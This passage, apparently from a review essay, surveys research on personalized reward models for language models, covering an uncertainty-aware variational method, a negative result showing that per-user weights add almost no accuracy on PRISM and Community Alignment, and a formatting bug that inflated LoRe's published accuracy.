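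Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, bring back the idea of a prior. LoRe estimates each new user's weights from that user's answers alone and gives no indication of how reliable they are. Lee and colleagues' neural network turns each answer into a Gaussian estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. In each dimension, the combined estimate is

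μ = Σᵢ (μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²)

so precise estimates count for more. If one answer suggests 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another suggests 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is 0.74. The user's weights then depend on how close this estimate is to each basis function's own position in the space. Training encourages users' estimates to stay near these positions, so someone with only a few answers benefits from patterns in the population.

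On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method correctly predicted 61.8% of choices, compared with 60.1% for a single shared model. Once the language model has processed a new user's answers, the method computes that user's weights in under a millisecond, while methods that fit the weights step by step take around a tenth of a second.

### From one response to a long task

These experiments concern single responses, which are simpler than the sequential tasks in the rest of the literature. The user sees the complete response before judging it, so immediate reward is less likely to be confused with long-term value. The system also doesn't need transition probabilities, because it can generate several responses, compute w_u · φ(x, y) for each and return the highest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt, and the advantage over a shared reward model grew with the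 number of responses.

The formula also applies to longer tasks, because weighted rewards can be added up over time, as *Asking Smarter Questions* does for a robot's movements. Barreto and colleagues point out that methods such as successor features can produce a policy as soon as the user's weights are known.

However, errors matter more in a long task. If the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.05 for any response, the response with the highest learned reward is at most 0.1 worse for the user than the best one. If the reward is wrong by up to 0.05 at every step of a process with a discount factor of 0.95, a policy's value can be wrong by 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, and the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by 2. A planner also searches for states with high learned reward, including states that nobody has compared. And if people judge short clips by what they lead to, the shared basis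 will contain the soapy-hands mistake, which will then affect the reward learned for every new user.

### A negative result on real users

The case for a shared basis depends on people's weights differing in ways that a few answers can reveal. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this directly in November. They split each user's weights into two parts,

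w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is personal. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single shared reward model, so the change in accuracy shows what personalization contributes. Unlike LoRe, their method allows negative weights.

The experiments used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries that also records who made each comparison. The Community Alignment sample had 200 users, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. On this sample, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the gain came from the shared part of the model.

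Adapting to new users did not help either. With 60 users that the model had not seen before, the shared weights alone were 66.6% accurate:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.1% |

With only a few answers, the personal terms mostly fitted noise.

A negative result like this could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 simulated users who were given different stylistic likes and dislikes. A single shared reward predicted 52% of these users' choices, barely better than chance, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

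Eldagla and colleagues' replication of LoRe also casts doubt on its published figures. The code released with LoRe formatted the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response from the punctuation alone. With the formatting corrected, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that, in private correspondence, LoRe's authors attributed the discrepancy to this bug.

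It is less clear how the bug produced those results. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%. A single shared reward model should also have been able to exploit the punctuation, but its published accuracy was only 62.5%. Lee and colleagues' separate tests of LoRe, which used a different underlying language model, are therefore useful. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users in the training data and new users.

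| Dataset | Shared model, LoRe paper | LoRe, LoRe paper | Shared model, Lee | LoRe, Lee | Lee's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, LoRe's advantage disappears on two of the three datasets and is less than a point on the third. Their own method does well on PersonalLLM, but the users there are simulated, and each user's reward is defined as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. On the two datasets with real people, the method gains about two points over a shared model. Even if this small gain holds up, it doesn't prove that the personal weights are responsible. A stricter test would be to replace each user's answers with somebody else's.

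### Why personal weights may add so little

One explanation is that users mostly agree on this data, perhaps because one response in most pairs is clearer or more accurate. The shared weights worked as well for new users as for those in the training data, which fits this explanation. CAPE's results also fit it, since average preferences achieved most of what a full list could, even with simulated users chosen to have unusual tastes. But a shared model still mispredicts about a third of real choices. Some of these errors must come from noise, and some may come from personal taste. PRISM cannot separate the two, because its participants did not judge the same pairs.

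Another possibility is that each user gave too few answers. This is plausible for PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 comparisons per user. They also planted a preference in the PRISM data, with half the users favoring one direction and half the opposite, and 15 comparisons per user were enough to raise accuracy from 54% to 83%. But the planted preference was very strong. It shifted the difference between two responses by half its typical length along a single direction, whereas a difference spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would have only 1/64 of its length in each. Real tastes could be much weaker and need far more answers.

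A shortage of answers less convincingly explains why personal weights showed no benefit on Community Alignment. Even the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons did not benefit, and an average gain of just half a point across the 200 users would probably have been visible.

The differences might also not be linear in the features the model uses. Eldagla and colleagues took their features from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to encourage the model to preserve information about what people disagree on. Barreto and colleagues' failed attempt to adapt an ordinary reward model supports this explanation, as does the small gain on PRISM that Lee and colleagues obtained by retraining the network that produces the features. The planted preferences do not rule it out, because they show only that the method can find a difference that is present in the features.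 Eldagla and colleagues caution that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

This last explanation seems the most likely for Community Alignment, although real agreement between users could produce the same result. Preferences may also depend on the topic. The CAPE paper notes that one person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. A model with one weight vector per user would average these two preferences, so much of what that person consistently wants would look like noise.
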